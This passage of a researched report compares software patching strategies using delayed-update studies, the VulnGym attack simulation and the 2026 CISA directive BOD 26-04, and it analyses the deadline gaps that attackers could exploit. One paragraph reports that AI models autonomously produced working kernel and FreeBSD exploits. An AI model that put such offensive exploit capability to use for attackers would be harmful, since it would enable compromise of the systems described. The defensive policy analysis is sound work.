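| Immediate | none | 360 | 22–58% | 1–4.9 |
| Planned | 1 month | 357 | 58–64% | 4.9–6.2 |
| Reactive | 1 month | 44 | 61–67% | 5.5–7.0 |
| Informed reactive | 1 month | 44 | 58–67% | 4.9–7.0 |
| Planned | 3 months | 350 | 72–75% | 9.1–10.5 |
| Reactive | 3 months | 44 | 74–76% | 9.8–11.3 |
| Planned | 7 months | 337 | 86–88% | 21.7–24.5 |
| Reactive | 7 months | 44 | 85–86% | 19.4–21.7 |

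The odds are the chance of compromise divided by the chance of avoiding it. A 22% chance of compromise gives odds of about 2 to 7, and a 58% chance gives odds of about 7 to 5, which are 4.9 times as high.

With a one-month delay, the reactive strategy needed only 12% as many updates as the planned one and had almost the same risk. Judging from the percentages, the sample was about 72 campaigns, so the two strategies differed by about two campaigns. Paying for early information made a similarly small difference, and no difference at longer delays.

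In practice, the reactive strategy is a slow schedule that skips versions with no known security fix, rather than emergency patching. It starts when someone publishes a flaw, as the severity triggers of Dey and colleagues do, and then waits at least a month.

The study by Di Tizio and colleagues probably makes delayed strategies look more alike than they are. It counts a campaign as successful if the campaign would have encountered a vulnerable version in any single month, so a flaw left open for one month counts the same as one left open for a year. It also assumes that every campaign continues until 2020, which gives each one many chances to succeed.

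Their method also replays the same campaigns under every strategy, so the finding is better advice for one firm than for a whole industry. If most firms updated reactively, they would leave open any flaw that a vendor had fixed without announcing it, and attackers would have more reason to look for such flaws.

### A simulated year of attacks

*VulnGym* (Della Penna, Parracino and colleagues, 2026) compares patching rules on a simulated network of 100 machines, using real flaws published in 2020. The defender scans for flaws once a week and spends the rest of the week patching them one at a time. Each patch takes between one and about twelve days, depending on the kind of flaw and the number of machines. Patching a machine removes an intruder unless the intruder has already set up a lasting way back in.

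The attackers imitate two real groups and exploit only flaws that are on CISA's list and in products those groups are known to target. APT41 tries to steal or destroy data, and APT28 tries to knock machines out of service. Each succeeds if it does this to at least three database machines within a year. Both can get in from the internet or through a phishing email to an employee.

The table gives the share of 100 simulated years in which the attacker succeeded in a layered network with the databases in the deepest layer. Compared with regular effort, each patch takes 50% longer at low effort and half as long at high effort.

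| Which flaws the defender patches first | APT41: low, regular, high effort | APT28: low, regular, high effort |
|---|---|---|
| Those on the most important machines | 56%, 30%, 3% | 98%, 94%, 81% |
| Those with the highest severity scores | 100%, 100%, 83% | 99%, 99%, 94% |
| Those on the best-connected machines | 100%, 100%, 92% | 100%, 100%, 99% |

Without a defender, both attackers always succeeded. Patching the most important machines first made a large difference against APT41 and a small one against APT28, which needs only one action to disable a database machine it can reach.

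Against APT41 at regular effort, the severity rule did better than the importance rule on the usual measures of a patching team. It took an average of 7 days to patch a flaw and left a mean backlog of 11 flaws, compared with 10 days and 14 flaws for the importance rule. A team judged by its speed or backlog would have chosen the severity rule, even though the attacker always won under it.

The importance rule has a built-in advantage, however. The attacker's reward for each action rises with the machine's importance, which the defender also uses to rank machines, so the defender in effect knows what the attacker wants. Della Penna and colleagues argue that this is realistic for attackers who pursue an organisation's most valuable assets. It is less realistic when the defender has misjudged which assets those are.

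The attackers also learned their strategies with no defender present. During a test, they can choose among the flaws still open, but they never learn which rule the defender uses or how to get around it. An attacker trained against the importance rule might do better than 3%, just as newly trained attackers defeated a leading defender in Potteiger and colleagues' tests.

The experiments also do not vary the weekly cycle or allow emergency patching. If a more urgent flaw turns up during a repair, the defender finishes the current repair first. The simulator has an option to interrupt repairs, so researchers could use it to compare a pure schedule with one that allows overrides.

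### Cheaper exploits and less time

In the game of Jiang and colleagues, the better rule depends on the cost of an exploit, and that cost is falling. They cite a November 2026 OpenAI report on an automated audit of the Linux kernel, which produced working exploits in a controlled setting. The exploits cost an average of $359 each in model usage fees, and the full workflow cost $1,279 per exploit. OpenAI gives both figures as upper bounds. The exploits raise the privileges of someone who already has access to a machine, so an outside attacker would also need a way in.

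Anthropic describes similar abilities in its Mythos Preview model. On its own, the model wrote an exploit that gives anyone who can reach certain FreeBSD file servers full control of them without logging in. It also combined four flaws into one attack on a web browser. People without security expertise could use the model to find and exploit sophisticated flaws.

Attackers are also exploiting flaws sooner. Google Cloud's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) reports an estimated mean time to exploit of −7 days, meaning that exploitation begins on average a week before the patch comes out. The mean was 63 days in 2018 and −1 day in 2024, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. A few flaws that attackers used for months before a patch existed can pull the mean below zero, so attackers may still exploit many flaws only after the patch. Rapid7 (2026)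 counted 146 newly disclosed flaws of high or critical severity with confirmed exploitation in 2025, up from 71 a year earlier.

Exploitation is still rare, however. Jiang and colleagues found that only 0.41% of the flaws published between April 2021 and October 2026 were on CISA's list. They reran their game using public figures for the shares of flaws that attackers can reach over a network (74%) and that they can exploit automatically (23%). When exploits cost so much that the attacker built them for only 4% of flaws, evidence-first beat score-first by 138 points. Evidence-first also did better in the replay, but by only 28 points.

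In the model, defenders who patch in response to observed attacks do better when few flaws are exploited, but cheaper exploits shift the advantage towards those who patch by score. Nobody yet knows how far this shift has gone, because the model's costs have no dollar equivalent.

Waiting for evidence also takes time. Half of the flaws on CISA's list took more than 15 days to be added, and a quarter took more than 117. In the game, a slower list kept defenders' budgets on the score queue for longer, which hurt defenders with inaccurate scores and helped those with accurate ones.

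### The US directive of June 2026

US policy has also moved from relying on evidence to combining it with other signals. CISA's *BOD 22-01*, a 2021 directive binding on federal civilian agencies, set up the list and gave agencies two weeks to fix each flaw on it, or six months if the flaw's CVE number dated from before 2021. A separate directive covered systems reachable from the internet.

On 10 June 2026, CISA (2026) replaced both with a new directive, BOD 26-04. It warned that attackers' use of artificial intelligence may leave defenders less time between a patch and its exploitation. The deadline for each flaw now depends on four questions, which CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026) sets out:

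- Can outsiders reach the machine over a public network?
- Is the flaw on the list of known exploited vulnerabilities?
- Can an attacker automate every step needed to exploit it?
- Does the exploit give partial or total control of the machine?

The deadlines below come from CERT/CC's *How to Use the CISA Response Timeline SSVC Decision Tree*, a guide to applying the directive. "Check" means the agency must also look for signs that someone has already broken into the machine.

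| Machine publicly exposed | Exploit automatable | Control gained | Deadline if on the list | Deadline if not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Total | 3 days and check | 3 days |
| Yes | Yes | Partial | 3 days | 14 days |
| Yes | No | Total | 3 days and check | 14 days |
| Yes | No | Partial | 14 days | 60 days |
| No | Yes | Total | 3 days and check | 60 days |
| No | Yes | Partial | 14 days | 60 days |
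| No | No | Total | 14 days | next major upgrade |
| No | No | Partial | 14 days | next major upgrade |

Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk* explains that the deadlines can change as the facts do. For example, an unlisted flaw that gives an attacker total control and whose exploitation can be automated has a 3-day deadline on a public machine. If the agency takes the machine off the internet, the deadline becomes 60 days. If the flaw then appears on the list, the deadline returns to 3 days and the agency must check the machine.

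Under CISA's guidance for the most urgent cases, an agency should determine whether it is affected within 2 hours of the listing. Within 24 hours, it should collect evidence and then patch. Evidence comes first because data in a computer's memory disappears when the machine loses power. A report on any break-in is due within 72 hours.

Agencies have until 7 December 2026 to adopt the deadlines. In *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026), lawyers at Wiley Rein call the deadlines "bordering on unrealistic". They also note that the guidance doesn't cover flaws that attackers exploit before CISA lists them, or flaws without a patch.

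### What the models imply for the directive

The 2021 directive was close to an evidence-first rule, since a flaw had to be on the list to get a deadline. The new directive resembles the combined rule in Jiang and colleagues' game because it still gives priority to listed flaws but also uses exposure and automation, which determine the loss weight in the game. The combined rule beat evidence-first in 201 of the 252 settings tested, so the model supports the change. But the game allocates a fixed budget, while the directive sets deadlines and assumes that agencies can find the staff to meet them. Jiang and colleagues say that evaluating the directive would require data on how agencies carry it out.

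Like the attacker in the game, real attackers can work out most of the deadlines. They can read the directive, CISA publishes its answers to three of the four questions for every flaw, and attackers can answer the fourth by scanning the internet.

The bottom two rows of the table probably give attackers the best opportunity. A flaw that gives total control of an internal machine, but can't be exploited automatically, may stay open until the next major upgrade unless CISA lists it. An attacker who got in through a deceptive email could use such a flaw quietly, and CISA can't list it until somebody notices. In Axelrod and Iliev's terms, the long deadline raises the exploit's persistence, and its high stealth delays the listing that would shorten the deadline.

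The directive's deadlines also don't depend on how important a machine is. An agency's main database and a spare laptop have the same deadline if both are internal and have the same flaw. In VulnGym, where attackers could start from inside the network, ranking flaws by importance was the only rule that greatly reduced an attacker's success. The deadlines are upper limits, so an agency could meet them and use its remaining time to patch its most important internal machines early.

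Di Tizio and colleagues' results suggest that the three-day deadline could help a great deal or hardly at all. An organisation that updates within days has between a 22% and a 58% chance of compromise, the two figures for the immediate strategy, depending on how often attackers get in before it updates. If they attack before the patch exists, no deadline can keep them out, and the agency has to find them afterwards. The directive requires a check for intruders in only three of the sixteen cases, all involving listed flaws. An exposed machine with an unlisted flaw may have to be patched in three days without anyone checking whether an intruder is already there.

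How attackers respond will also depend on how many of their targets follow the rule. The directive binds only federal civilian agencies, though FedRAMP (2026), the programme that approves cloud services for government use, is making matching rules mandatory by the same date. Criminals who attack everyone will barely notice the change, because the rule covers few of their targets. Jiang and colleagues prove that when few defenders adopt a rule, replaying past attacks gives nearly the right loss for those who do, so an agency worried mainly about such criminals can learn from a replay. Spies who target federal agencies have a strong reason to adapt, because almost all their targets must follow the rule.

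Agencies bound by a deadline may still miss it. The 2021 directive required agencies to report their progress but, according to SecurityWeek, didn't penalise those that were late. An attacker who expects agencies to miss their deadlines has less reason to build different exploits.
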